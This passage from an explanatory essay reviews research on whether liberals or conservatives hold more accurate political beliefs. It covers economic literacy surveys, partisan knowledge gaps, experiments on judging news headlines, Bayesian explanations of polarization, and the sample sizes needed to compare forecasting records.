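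Klein still trusted the result, partly because he thought the statements on licensing, living standards, monopoly and trade had no clear political slant, and the left did worst on those too. Buturovic had also asked people to place some of the statements on an ideological scale, and they either found this difficult or saw no slant. But a statement can conflict with someone's views without looking political. Someone who distrusts big companies has a reason to call the biggest one a monopoly, even if they don't see the statement as left-wing.

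### The second survey

In December 2010 Buturovic gave a new group of respondents the original eight statements and nine more that challenged conservatives, libertarians or both. Econ Journal Watch's *New Buturovic-Klein Survey on Economic Enlightenment, Results Coming May 2011* listed them in advance. The nine included claims that Buturovic and Klein treated as false, such as that immigrants' participation in the market makes American citizens worse off, that war makes a country's citizens better off, and that legalising drugs would enrich street gangs. They treated as true the claim that banning abortion would increase black-market abortions.

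Klein wanted his own side to do well on a balanced test, and he told WNYC Studios' *everyone rejects inconvenient facts* that he had hoped to vindicate the first study by showing that the left still did much worse. Instead, the left did much better than the right overall on the nine new statements. Among libertarians, 89% agreed that drug prohibition fails to reduce people's access to drugs, a claim Klein considered plainly false and "overly convenient" for opponents of prohibition. About 44% of the very conservative and 31% of libertarians denied that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, compared with 4% of progressives. Klein also wrote in *I Was Wrong, and So Are You* (*The Atlantic*, 2011) that 78% of libertarians believed gun-control laws fail to reduce access to guns.

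In *Economic Enlightenment Revisited* (2011), Buturovic and Klein withdrew the finding about the left and did not offer a new ranking. Every group did poorly across all 17 statements, and each tended to do worst on those that challenged its own positions. CJR's *A Columnist Recants, but the WSJ Edit Page Won’t Hear it* (2011) reported that the *Wall Street Journal*, which had published Klein's original claim, declined a follow-up.

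Some readers thought Klein had been right the first time. In *Thoughts on Daniel Klein's studies of economic literacy*, John Markley (2011) argued that the new statements were vaguer than the old ones. Prohibition makes drugs more expensive and riskier to buy, but in everyday English people still have "access" to something they can get if they want it. "Means more" is ambiguous too. A miser may care more about a dollar than a poor man does, and some economists deny that anyone can compare how much two people value the same thing. The answer key in Econ Journal Watch's advance list marked disagreement as wrong for the statements on drugs and guns, presumably by mistake, since Klein describes the opposite scoring.

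Markley's best example is the statement that both parties to a voluntary transaction "necessarily" come away better off. It is false, because people sometimes regret what they buy. But if 95% of such transactions benefit both parties, someone who believes the figure is 100% gets the question wrong, while someone who believes it is 20% gets it right. Markley compares it to asking whether the Earth is 5 billion years old, to which someone who thinks it is 6,000 years old would correctly answer no.

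A reader called JOR replied that nearly every opinion about voluntary exchange leads to the correct answer, so it is telling that any libertarians missed it. That is a fair criticism of those libertarians, but it doesn't make the question a good way to compare groups. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking what percentage of transactions benefit both parties and scoring answers by their distance from the best available estimate.

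Hill and Markley make the same kind of complaint about opposite halves of the test. Each thinks people lost credit for defensible answers to badly worded statements, but neither has direct evidence of how respondents understood the wording. A pilot study that asked people to explain their answers could have provided some. Without it, the second survey is good evidence that the first exaggerated the gap, but weak evidence that no gap exists.

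### Equal scores, unequal knowledge

Kuehn (2010), in *Identification Problems in Economic Enlightenment Surveys*, argued before the second survey that a score mixes what people know, how often they answer a factual question with their values, and whether those values happen to point to the right answer. Balancing the survey with more questions that challenge conservatives would not, on its own, separate these three things.

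To illustrate Kuehn's argument, suppose the members of faction A answer 20% of questions according to their politics and the other 80% from knowledge, which is right three times in four. Political answers are always wrong on uncongenial questions and always right on congenial ones. Members of A therefore get 20% + 80% × 1/4 = 40% of uncongenial questions wrong and 80% × 1/4 = 20% of congenial ones, the error rates used above. Faction B is more partisan but better informed. Its members answer 40% of questions according to their politics, and their knowledge is right five times in six, so they get 50% of uncongenial questions wrong and 10% of congenial ones.

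On a balanced set of eight questions, both factions average 2.4 errors, even though B knows more, because B's politics interferes more with its answers.

Reporting the two kinds of question separately would show both differences. In this simple model, the gap between a faction's two error rates equals the share of questions it answers from politics, which is 20% for A and 40% for B. The calculation works only if the questions are equally difficult and equally uncongenial to each side. The 2011 results give little reason to assume that, since libertarians' error rates ranged from 31% to 89% on just the three new statements for which Klein singled them out.

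### The gap across 187 questions

Buturovic and Klein's statements were about policies and principles. Most surveys of political knowledge cover more specific facts, such as whether the budget deficit has grown. In *A Gap in Our Understanding*, Roush and Sood (2022) collected 187 such questions, with 162,083 answers, from 47 American surveys conducted between 1986 and 2016. For each question, they worked out which party the correct answer favoured and compared the shares of Democrats and Republicans who knew it.

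On average, the party that a fact favoured was ahead by 6.5 percentage points, and the median lead was 4.6. On 28% of the questions, the party with less reason to like the fact knew it better. The gaps ranged from 16 points in that direction to 49 in the expected direction. Of the gaps in the expected direction, 45% were too small to distinguish from chance, although the average question had 939 respondents.

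Those figures measure the effect of congeniality, not which party knows more. About 42% of both Democrats and Republicans answered the average question correctly. The period may partly explain this tie, because falling unemployment is congenial to whichever party holds the presidency, and each party held it for about half of those years. A researcher who uses only surveys from one president's term has in effect chosen questions that favor one party.

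Roush and Sood concede that their collection is not a random sample of political facts, and that gaps may be larger on facts nobody asked about. But in two of the three studies that supplied questions, political scientists wrote them expecting large partisan gaps, and the third gathered questions that seemed to matter to one party or the other. This should have made the average gap larger than it would be on ordinary facts.

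A gap of 6.5 points per question would produce a difference of only about half an error on an eight-question test, even if every question favoured the same side. Liberals and conservatives in the 2010 economics survey differed by three errors, or 38 points per question. Some of that larger gap probably comes from comparing ideological groups rather than parties, and from counting errors instead of correct answers. But people can also answer statements about rent control and free trade by giving their opinion of the policy, which is harder to do with a question about the deficit, and a test's slant matters most on topics where politics most affects the answers.

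Gaps are larger on some subjects, and they favour different parties. The federal deficit fell from $255 billion to $22 billion during Bill Clinton's first term, but in late 1996 only 39% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans knew that it had fallen. In 1988, Democrats were less likely than Republicans to know that inflation and unemployment had fallen under Ronald Reagan. Roush and Sood suspect that some gaps of this kind reflect vague answer options more than ignorance. If unemployment rises from 4.0% to 4.2%, a Democrat and a Republican who both know the figures may reasonably disagree about whether it "got worse" or "stayed about the same". Gaps were 6.6 points wider on questions with such options. Vague wording does not easily explain the gap on the deficit, which had fallen by more than 90%, though partisan guessing may have contributed.

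Whoever writes the answer options can also change which side a fact favours. One question about American deaths in the Iraq war offered four figures, ranging from about 4,000, the correct answer, to 20,000. That made the truth look like good news for Republicans. If the options had started at 500, the same number would have looked like bad news. Someone also has to decide which answers count as correct. Roush and Sood dropped two questions about weapons of mass destruction because an earlier dataset had marked the belief that Iraq possessed them as correct.

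### Choosing a fair set

The most direct remedy is to include equal numbers of questions whose correct answers are unwelcome to each side. Someone must decide which questions those are, and the monopoly statement shows how easily that judgement goes wrong. A better check than intuition might be to use Hill's ignorant partisans. Before running the survey, researchers could work out how a person with no knowledge but firm political loyalties would answer each question, once for the left and once for the right. If the two imaginary people get different scores, the set is slanted, and the 2010 statements would have given them very different scores.

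Researchers can also draw questions at random from a source that neither side controls. Silver suggested school economics exams or surveys of academic economists. Random selection prevents researchers from picking their favourites, but short tests will often be lopsided by chance. Suppose half the questions in a large pool are uncongenial to one side and half to the other. About 29% of random eight-question tests will contain six or more that are uncongenial to the same side. With the error rates used above, a six–two split means that one side averages 2.8 errors and the other 2.0. With 100 questions, a split at least as uneven as 60–40 occurs only about 6% of the time, and at 60–40 the error rates are 32% and 28%. Drawing conclusions about knowledge in general therefore requires many questions as well as many people.

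Random sampling also reproduces any slant in the pool of questions. Exam boards write questions about what economists teach, and statistical agencies publish figures on what governments have decided to measure. The choice of subject can matter even more. Kuehn, though a critic of the 2010 study, assumed that many standard findings in economics fit conservative and libertarian values. If so, even a fair sample of economics questions will tend to favour the right. Roush and Sood note that Democratic climate policy started from the correct belief that people are warming the planet and Republican policy from its denial, so a fair sample of climate questions should favour the left. Either test could reveal a real gap in knowledge of its subject, but not which side has the more accurate world-model overall.

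Counting every question equally is also a choice. One survey in Roush and Sood's collection asked what office Tommy Thompson held (he was George W. Bush's health secretary), and a mistake about that does less damage than a mistake about the causes of global warming. Weighting questions by importance would reflect this, but the choice of weights, like the choice of questions, can favor one side. In the balanced set of eight, each side makes 2.4 errors. Doubling the weight of the four questions uncongenial to the left raises the left's error rate to 33% and lowers the right's to 27%, even with the same answers. Researchers who use weights should at least fix them before seeing any results, and show how the ranking changes under the weights each side would prefer.

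### If one side has more to be wrong about

Giving each side the same number of uncongenial questions may hide a real difference in accuracy. Suppose that 100 facts matter to politics, and that 70 of them are uncongenial to one side and 30 to the other, perhaps because the first side has built more of its programme on false beliefs. Each side again gets 40% of uncongenial questions wrong and 20% of the rest. Over all 100 facts, the first side makes 34 errors and the second makes 26. On a balanced test of 100 questions, each side would make 30.

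A balanced test can still show whether one side copes worse with unwelcome facts. If the first side got 50% of uncongenial questions wrong and the second got 40%, a balanced test of 100 questions would show 35 errors against 30. But it can't show whether one side has more unwelcome facts to cope with, because the researchers chose how many uncongenial questions each side would face.

Markley thought the economics surveys showed a sign of this second asymmetry. He argued that the statements challenging the left were mostly plain claims about what policies do, while those meant to catch the right were abstract, ambiguous or designed as traps, as if ordinary errors on the right were hard to find. But the claims about immigration, war and black-market abortions were about as plain as those about rent control. A libertarian economist also may not be the best person to think of facts that count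 against libertarian views, which is one argument for letting opponents nominate each other's questions in a contest.

Nobody has a list of all the facts that matter to politics, so nobody knows what share of them is congenial to each side. Researchers can still sample questions from a broad pool by a rule fixed in advance, and report each side's total score along with its error rates on congenial and uncongenial questions. If one side has a worse total but the same error rates as the other on both kinds of question, its members handle unwelcome facts as well as their opponents do, but the pool contains more facts that are unwelcome to them.

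## Does one side judge news and evidence better?

Knowledge quizzes test what people have already learned. Psychologists also study how people judge claims that are new to them, usually by showing them a mix of true and false news headlines and asking which are true. In related experiments, people assess the quality of a study or an argument. If both sides saw the same new information, the side that judged it better would tend to end up with the more accurate worldview.

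### Discernment and readiness to believe

Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, which is different from a general readiness to believe. Someone who calls every headline false accepts no falsehoods but shows no discernment, and neither does someone who calls every headline true. Psychologists measure discernment and readiness to believe separately using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise.

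In this theory, each claim strikes a person as more or less plausible. True claims seem more plausible on average than false ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the person has to set a threshold and call everything above it true. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the averages, so it is positive for people who are reluctant to believe claims and negative for people who believe them readily.

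Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, give the formulas. If a person accepts a share H of true claims and a share F of false ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84.

Suppose someone accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones when the claims are congenial, meaning that they would favour the person's own side if true. When the claims are uncongenial, the same person accepts 60% of true ones and 20% of false ones.

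| Claims | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | d′ | c | Judged correctly, if half are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 | 70% |
| Uncongenial | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | +0.29 | 70% |

A person can be equally good at telling true headlines from false ones whether or not the headlines suit their politics, yet need less convincing to believe the ones that do. Such a person might believe congenial falsehoods twice as often as uncongenial ones, and reject uncongenial truths twice as often as congenial ones. A study that used only false headlines would make this person look worse at judging congenial news than uncongenial news.

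The 70% scores are equal because the test used as many false headlines as true ones, as most experiments do. Outside the laboratory, most of the news people see is true. If 95% of the claims were true, the same person would misjudge 21% of the congenial claims and 39% of the uncongenial ones. Nearly all the mistakes about uncongenial claims would be rejections of true ones.

Some earlier researchers measured partisan bias by whether people were worse at telling true news from false when the news was congenial. By that definition, the person in the table has no bias. Gawronski and his colleagues instead define partisan bias as the shift in threshold, and they cite a reanalysis of one earlier dataset that found a large shift. In their own four experiments, with 2,423 participants, partisan bias predicted belief in falsehoods better than poor discernment did.

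### Judging headlines

The largest review of such experiments is Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), which pools 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. About a third of the participants were American and just over half European. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also slightly better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, so they erred towards disbelief.

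In 31 of the samples, researchers compared congenial with uncongenial news. Congeniality changed discernment by 0.08, which chance could explain, but changed scepticism by 0.78. Pfänder and Altay found that people were unduly sceptical of news that did not suit them, but found no clear sign that people were gullible about news that did. Gawronski, interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding How We Interpret and Share Misinformation*, said the rejection of uncongenial truths was three times as large as gullibility.

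Those figures describe partisans in general. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) compared the parties by pooling the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 Democrats and Republicans made 256,337 judgements. They judged 68% of the headlines correctly. Average discernment (d′) was 1.19, and Republicans' was lower than Democrats' by 0.42. For someone with no leaning towards "true" or "false", a drop of about that size, from 1.4 to 1.0, lowers the share of correct judgements from about 76% to 69%. Republicans were also slightly more inclined to call any headline true.

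News that suited their politics swayed both Democrats and Republicans, and Sultan and colleagues found no credible difference in how much it swayed each party. On this evidence, Republicans were worse than Democrats at telling true news from false but had a similar partisan bias.

Other differences in the same data were at least as large. Discernment was 0.6 higher among people recruited through Amazon's MTurk, a marketplace for small online jobs, than among people recruited through the survey firm Lucid. Scores on a short test of analytical thinking also made more difference than party. Analytical thinkers were better at telling true from false, but congenial news moved their thresholds a little more than other people's. Formal education made no credible difference to discernment. Everyone did better when the headline was shown with its source, and Republicans improved most, so some of the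 party gap may depend on how much information the experimenter supplies.

### The people or the supply

One side could be worse at telling true claims from false ones because of how its members think or because of the claims they have to judge. In the United States, false claims that spread widely tend to favour the right.

In *Conservatives' susceptibility to political misperceptions* (2021), Garrett and Bond tried to avoid choosing claims by hand. Every two weeks from January to June 2019, they asked a panel of about 1,200 Americans to judge statements based on the ten true and ten false political stories that were getting the most engagement on social media. Each participant could judge up to 240 statements over the study. Conservatives were worse than liberals at telling true statements from false ones.

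A separate group of people rated whom each statement would benefit. They judged that 65% of the true statements favoured liberals and 10% favoured conservatives, while 46% of the false ones favoured conservatives and 23% favoured liberals. Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021) gives an example of each kind. It reports that 54% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans answered "definitely true" to a true report that inspectors had found extreme overcrowding in Texas migrant facilities. It also reports that 2% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans gave that answer to a false story that Hillary Clinton had sold American uranium to Russia in return for donations.

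Such a mixture would produce a gap even between two equally good judges. Suppose a liberal and a conservative both accept claims at the rates in the table above, and that both accept 70% of true and 30% of false claims that favour neither side. If they judge Garrett and Bond's mixture of statements, they will get these results:

| | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Judged correctly | d′ |
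|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 76% | 28% | 74% | 1.28 |
| Conservative | 65% | 32% | 66% | 0.83 |

Partisan bias usually pushes the liberal towards the right answer and the conservative away from it. An analyst who ignored the slant of the claims would report a 0.45 gap in discernment, even though the two people judge in exactly the same way.

When Garrett and Bond adjusted statistically for the slant of the claims, it explained much of the gap, but conservatives still did slightly worse. The two groups did about equally well when most of the true stories were politically neutral. As more of the true stories favoured one side or the other, liberals improved but conservatives did not improve as much, a difference the researchers could not explain.

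Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, drew 80 news items at random, half from 775,282 Google News articles and half from 710 items that three fact-checking sites had rated. Each of 1,393 Americans rated the accuracy of eight items from 0 to 6. The most liberal participants rated true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, and the most conservative rated them 0.6 points higher. Liberals' ratings, however, depended more on whether an item suited their politics. In subsets of the data where true and false items were more evenly balanced between left and right, both differences between liberals and conservatives tended to disappear.

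Liberals may have looked more biased partly because the sample's false items leaned further to the right than its true ones. A liberal who judged accuracy well would therefore also seem to favour news that suited their politics. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the estimated difference in bias hardly changed when the model also controlled for whether items were true, although the new estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

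Even with a balanced set, the result can depend on which headlines the researchers pick. Clemm von Hohenberg reanalysed a well-known experiment with 24 balanced headlines, in which Clinton supporters had shown better discernment than Trump supporters. When the analysis used random selections of 16 of those headlines, still balanced, the Clinton supporters' lead was statistically significant only 49.2% of the time. Some of that drop must come from noise, since a person's score is less reliable when it is based on fewer headlines. But a result that depends so much on the choice of headlines is weak evidence about the two parties.

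A gap of 0.42 across 31 experiments is harder to dismiss in this way. Sultan and his colleagues' model also allowed for whether each headline was congenial, so a simple imbalance like the one in the example should not explain the whole gap. But even when the headlines are balanced, what people saw before the experiment can still affect their answers. In the six experiments that measured recognition, people were far more likely to believe headlines they recognised, whether or not these were true. *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation* (Rao, Morstatter and Lerman, 2022) found that conservatives discussing COVID-19 on Twitter were more likely than liberals both to see misinformation and to share it. If Republicans have already seen more of the false headlines, they may do worse on a balanced set without being worse at judging headlines that are new to them.

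The supply of false stories also depends on the audience. People who invent stories for money write what readers will click on, so a surplus of false stories for conservatives might be a sign that conservatives believe them more readily. It might equally reflect what politicians share. According to *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, untrustworthy sites accounted for 5.9% of the links American Republican politicians posted in 2016–2018 and 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1%. A Republican who trusts Republican politicians therefore sees more falsehoods than a Democrat who trusts Democratic ones, even if both are equally careful.

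The experiments cannot fully separate these causes. They best support the view that the slant of the news in circulation accounts for a large part of the gap in the United States. Studies disagree on whether a difference in ability remains, and any such difference is modest.

### Who decides what is false?

Nearly all of these experiments take their false headlines from fact-checkers, whom many conservatives consider biased against them. If the fact-checkers do have this bias, conservatives would score badly for believing headlines that are true, or at least arguable.

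Researchers can instead ask people from both parties to decide what is trustworthy. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, a study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, pro-Trump users were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as pro-Biden users, but they also shared far more links to untrustworthy sites. This was true whether the sites were rated by politically balanced groups or only by Republicans. Mosleh and colleagues found similar patterns in other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

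The Republican raters' verdict is hard to attribute to liberal fact-checkers. But the raters judged whole websites, and an unreliable site publishes some true stories. Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter), provides verdicts on single posts. Any participating user can propose a note explaining why a post is misleading, and others vote on whether the note is helpful. A "bridging algorithm" counts a note as helpful only if users who usually disagree with one another approve of it.

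Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analysed 218,382 English-language notes proposed by users from January 2023 to June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed. They found that 60% of the notes were on posts by Republicans, and that 10.4% of these were rated "helpful", compared with 6.8% of the notes on posts by Democrats. Together, these differences meant that Republicans had 2.3 times as many posts that both camps judged misleading. Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample of posts, so posting volume does not appear to explain the gap.

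The first of those two ratios could partly reflect who writes notes. The second is harder to explain that way, because the algorithm is meant to reject notes that only one side likes. It accepted only 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts. However, the raters are volunteers, and *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* warns that they may not be as politically varied as the method assumes. The method also settles only questions on which opponents can agree, so posts about the most disputed matters may never get a verdict, and nobody knows which party would do worse on those.

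Experiments can use a simpler version of the same idea. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) used a false headline only if a left-leaning fact-checker and a right-leaning or centrist one had both debunked it, so the question of whether it was true was close to settled.

Sharing is a poor measure of belief. In Gawronski and colleagues' experiments, people could tell true statements from false ones reasonably well, but a statement's truth had little effect on whether they would share it. The studies of X and Twitter are good evidence that American conservatives share more falsehoods, but weaker evidence that they believe more of them.

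### Insight into one's own errors

People who cannot always tell true from false may still know when they are guessing. If so, they can be less confident in their wrong beliefs, and their Brier scores will be better for it. Geers, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *The political (a)symmetry of metacognitive insight into detecting misinformation*, looked for this ability in data from Garrett and Bond's panel, whose participants had stated their confidence in each answer.

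Their measure, meta-d′, captures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. They divide it by d′, because someone who knows more has more to be confident about. A ratio of 1 means people's confidence reflects all the information they used to answer. The measure does not test calibration. A person who is 95% sure when right and 85% sure when wrong has some insight, but is badly overconfident if they are wrong half the time.

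The average ratio across all the statements was close to 1, and Geers and colleagues found no credible difference between Republicans and Democrats. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, a separate 2023 study, also found that Democrats had better discernment but not better insight.

The parties did differ on statements whose correct answer went against the participant's side, meaning falsehoods that favoured their own party and truths that favoured the other. On these statements, Republicans' and conservatives' confidence was a considerably poorer guide to whether they were right, even after accounting for how much they knew. This matters for comparing world-models because errors do the most damage when people are as sure of them as they are of things they know. However, this is one result from six months in 2019, and it comes from the same participants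 and statements as Garrett and Bond's finding, so it does not independently support that finding.

### The same evidence with opposite conclusions

Judging headlines takes knowledge as well as fairness, so psychologists isolate fairness by giving two groups versions of the same information that differ only in which side they favour. Half the participants might read that a study supports gun control, and the other half that a study with identical methods undermines it. Everyone then rates the methods. If liberals give higher ratings when the study supports gun control, and conservatives when it undermines it, both are judging the evidence by its conclusion.

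Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 such experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019). They measured bias as the correlation between whether information suited people's politics and how favourably people judged it. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Either figure means that people rated information that suited their politics about half a standard deviation more favourably than information that didn't.

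Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied in *False Equivalence* that these experiments did not show the two sides to be equally biased. They argued that most of the experimenters had wanted to demonstrate bias in general, so they had picked topics and materials on which both sides would show it. Studies designed this way can hide a real difference, just as a quiz with the same number of awkward questions for each side can hide that one side is wrong about more things. Baron and Jost also argued that the experiments did not measure irrational bias, because it can be reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts what one already has grounds to believe. In their view, calling a judgment biased makes no sense without some standard of accuracy.

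In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto and his colleagues answered that the studies covered many of the central issues in American politics, and that a fair comparison has to give both sides a similar motive and opportunity to be biased. They had also chosen the studies least open to the argument about reasonable doubt.

On the first point, the two sides in this exchange were partly answering different questions. Giving both political sides equal temptation is the right way to test whether one is more easily tempted, and neither seems to be by much, at least on the topics researchers have tried. This method can't show which side faces more temptation in ordinary life. Garrett and Bond's count of viral claims is better evidence on that question. The finding of equal bias also fits a quite different kind of experiment by Sultan and his colleagues, which found that headlines that suit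 their politics sway both parties about equally.

### When distrust is reasonable

The argument about reasonable doubt rests on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose half of all studies of the death penalty are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are so flawed that their results are no better than coin tosses. Ann is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and Bob thinks there is only a 20% chance that it does. Both read a study that finds it does.

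Ann thinks a sound study would probably find that the death penalty deters, and Bob thinks it probably would not. By Bayes' rule, Ann should now think this study 62% likely to be sound, and Bob should think it 29% likely. An experimenter who asked them to rate its quality would see a large partisan gap, though neither has made a mistake. But both should also become more confident that the death penalty deters, with Ann going from 80% to 92% and Bob from 20% to 43%. If Bob dismisses the study and stays at 20%, he has broken Bayes' rule, and if he becomes surer that the death penalty does not deter, he has made an even larger error.

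Ratings of a study's quality therefore cannot prove unfairness unless the researcher knows what people had good reason to believe beforehand. Bob's doubts are only as reasonable as his original 20%. To check that figure, the researcher has to compare similar beliefs with what turns out to be true.

In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) removed the difference in prior beliefs by randomly assigning identities to 1,411 American adults across two experiments. Neither group had more prior knowledge than the other, yet people still set a lower threshold for accepting information that suited their new identity. Bayesian doubt based on different knowledge cannot explain this, so at least some partisan bias comes from a wish to protect one's side. The experiments don't show how much of the bias between real Democrats and Republicans has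 this source, because real partisans do differ in what they know and have cared about their parties for years.

Differences in trust can also make people's beliefs diverge. If two people are undecided about a claim, and one thinks a newspaper is right 80% of the time while the other thinks it is right 40% of the time, a single report supporting the claim leaves the first 80% confident in it and the second 40% confident. Partisans do trust different sources. In experiments reviewed in the American Psychological Association's statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, liberals and conservatives each believed misinformation more when it came from their own side's sources, because they considered those sources more credible. British participants in *Would I lie to you?* thought politicians from the opposing party made more inaccurate claims.

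Even people who agree about how reliable the evidence is can disagree more after seeing it. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, describes two people considering the best economic policy and the best immigration policy. The first gives a 37.5% chance that the liberal option is best on both, 12.5% that the conservative option is best on both, and 25% to each of the two mixed cases, and so is 62.5% sure of the liberal option on each issue. The second has the same beliefs with liberal and conservative swapped. Both then learn that the mixed cases are impossible, which makes the first 75% sure of the liberal option on each issue and the second 75% sure of the conservative one. However, Danenberg proves that some stronger forms of divergence, which involve beliefs about combinations of issues, cannot result from Bayesian learning on shared evidence.

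People can often predict which way their own opinions will move, although they cannot in the examples above. Under the standard theory, someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. *Rational Polarization*, by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, gives the example of G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Cohen had no view on a certain philosophical distinction, but he could predict that his view would depend on which school he chose, because most Oxford students accepted the distinction and most Harvard students did not.

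Most psychologists treat predictable shifts of this kind as irrational. Dorst argues that they can be rational when evidence is easier to read in one direction than in the other. His example is a word puzzle with missing letters, where the solver has to judge whether any word fits. Finding a word settles the question, but a solver who finds none can't be sure whether no word fits or they missed an obvious one.

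Some invented numbers show how this can lead to drift. Suppose half of all puzzles have a solution, and a solver finds 40% of the solutions that exist. On the standard calculation, a solver who finds nothing should lower their confidence that there is a solution from 50% to 37.5%, which keeps their average confidence over all the puzzles at 50%. Dorst thinks it may be reasonable to stay closer to 50%, because the solver doesn't know how much to read into the failure. If they drop only to 45%, their average confidence rises to 56%. Trying the puzzles still makes them more accurate. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, improves from 0.25 to 0.192, almost as good as the 0.188 from the standard calculation. But after hundreds of puzzles they will be wrongly sure that well over half have solutions.

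Dorst applies this to confirmation bias, the habit of examining opposing arguments more harshly than those for one's own side. People who already hold a view are better at spotting flaws in arguments against it, so studying those arguments is often the quickest way for them to learn something definite. The flaws they find are real, so they become more accurate about those arguments, but they leave the flaws in their own side's arguments undiscovered. Two factions that both did this would drift apart, even though each step would seem sensible to the people taking it. A scoring rule would still penalise whichever faction had drifted further from the truth.

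## Does one side forecast better?

Forecasts avoid several of the problems with quizzes and headline experiments. Nobody can look up next year's growth rate, and a researcher who writes a question about it doesn't know which side the answer will favour. The question is settled once an agreed source reports the figure. Researchers also don't need to judge whether partisans have good reasons for distrusting a piece of evidence if they can wait and see who was right.

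Even so, very few forecasting records can support a comparison between factions, because the differences are usually small and the outcomes that would reveal them tend to be correlated.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose Democrats give each of a series of events a 60% chance, Republicans give each a 40% chance, and the events are close to toss-ups. On every event, one side gets a Brier penalty of 0.16 and the other gets 0.36, a difference of 0.2. If neither side forecasts better, each will win about half the time. A side with an average advantage of 0.02 per event will win 55% of the time. Finding out which side forecasts better therefore takes many events, just as it takes many tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 55% of the time from a fair one.

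The usual formula for the number of questions is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ d]²

where d is the average difference that researchers want to detect, and s is the standard deviation of the difference from question to question. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. With d = 0.02 and s = 0.2, n is 784. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because n counts questions. A survey of a million voters about one election still has only one outcome.

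The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and political questions seldom are. In a good year for Democrats, they win the presidency, most of the close Senate races and a good many House seats, so a faction that leaned the right way on one question probably leaned the right way on all of them. If r is the correlation between the score differences on any two questions, n questions are worth only

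n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. At r = 0.1, which is a weak correlation, 100 questions are worth about nine. Adding more questions of the same kind is almost useless, because the total can never exceed 1/r, or ten. Researchers would need fresh events instead. If every presidential election supplied 100 such questions, and elections had nothing to do with one another, collecting the equivalent of 784 independent questions would take 86 elections, or more than 340 years.

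Questions about many countries and subjects are less correlated with each other, and a larger real difference in accuracy takes fewer questions to detect. But a faction can easily score well over one or two years in one country because its side was winning.

### Pundits in 2008

Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues checked predictions that American columnists, politicians and television guests made between September 2007 and December 2008. In their study, *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, written for a public policy course at Hamilton College, liberals predicted better than conservatives. During that period, Barack Obama won the presidency and Democrats gained seats in Congress.

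The team started with a list of 56 columnists and talk show guests. The columnists were widely read and balanced between left and right, and the guests had appeared at least five times on the main Sunday shows. The team drew 25 people at random and later added the columnist George Will. They searched a sample of each person's columns and appearances and found 472 predictions in total that they could check. Faculty and students at the college rated each person's ideology from 1, the most conservative, to 9, the most liberal.

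The coders turned each prediction's wording into a number, from 1 for "will not happen" to 5 for "will happen". They coded the outcome as 1 or 5 and took the gap between prediction and outcome as the error. This method penalises the gap rather than its square, so it is not a proper scoring rule and favours people who sound certain.

Ideology had the largest standardised effect of any variable. According to the team's model, the most conservative and most liberal people in the sample differed by nearly two points on the four-point error scale. All the variables together explained only 15.6% of the variation in errors (an R-squared of 0.156). A second analysis, of each person's overall record, had an R-squared of 0.5, but it used nine variables to explain the scores of 26 people. With so few people, nine variables unrelated to accuracy would explain 36% of the variation on average.

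Party loyalty alone would have produced many of the correct predictions. Ed Rendell, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, got 15 of 20 right, although the coders thought he seemed to be reciting partisan rhetoric. To address this, Donaldson and colleagues repeated the analysis without predictions about the November elections. Liberals still came out ahead, which makes the result harder to attribute to election luck. But the remaining predictions came from the same 16 months, when the economy was collapsing under a Republican president. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had the best score, with 15 of 17 right, mostly on the coming crisis. He may have understood the economy better than the others, but anyone inclined to think badly of George W. Bush's economic record would also have predicted well in 2008.

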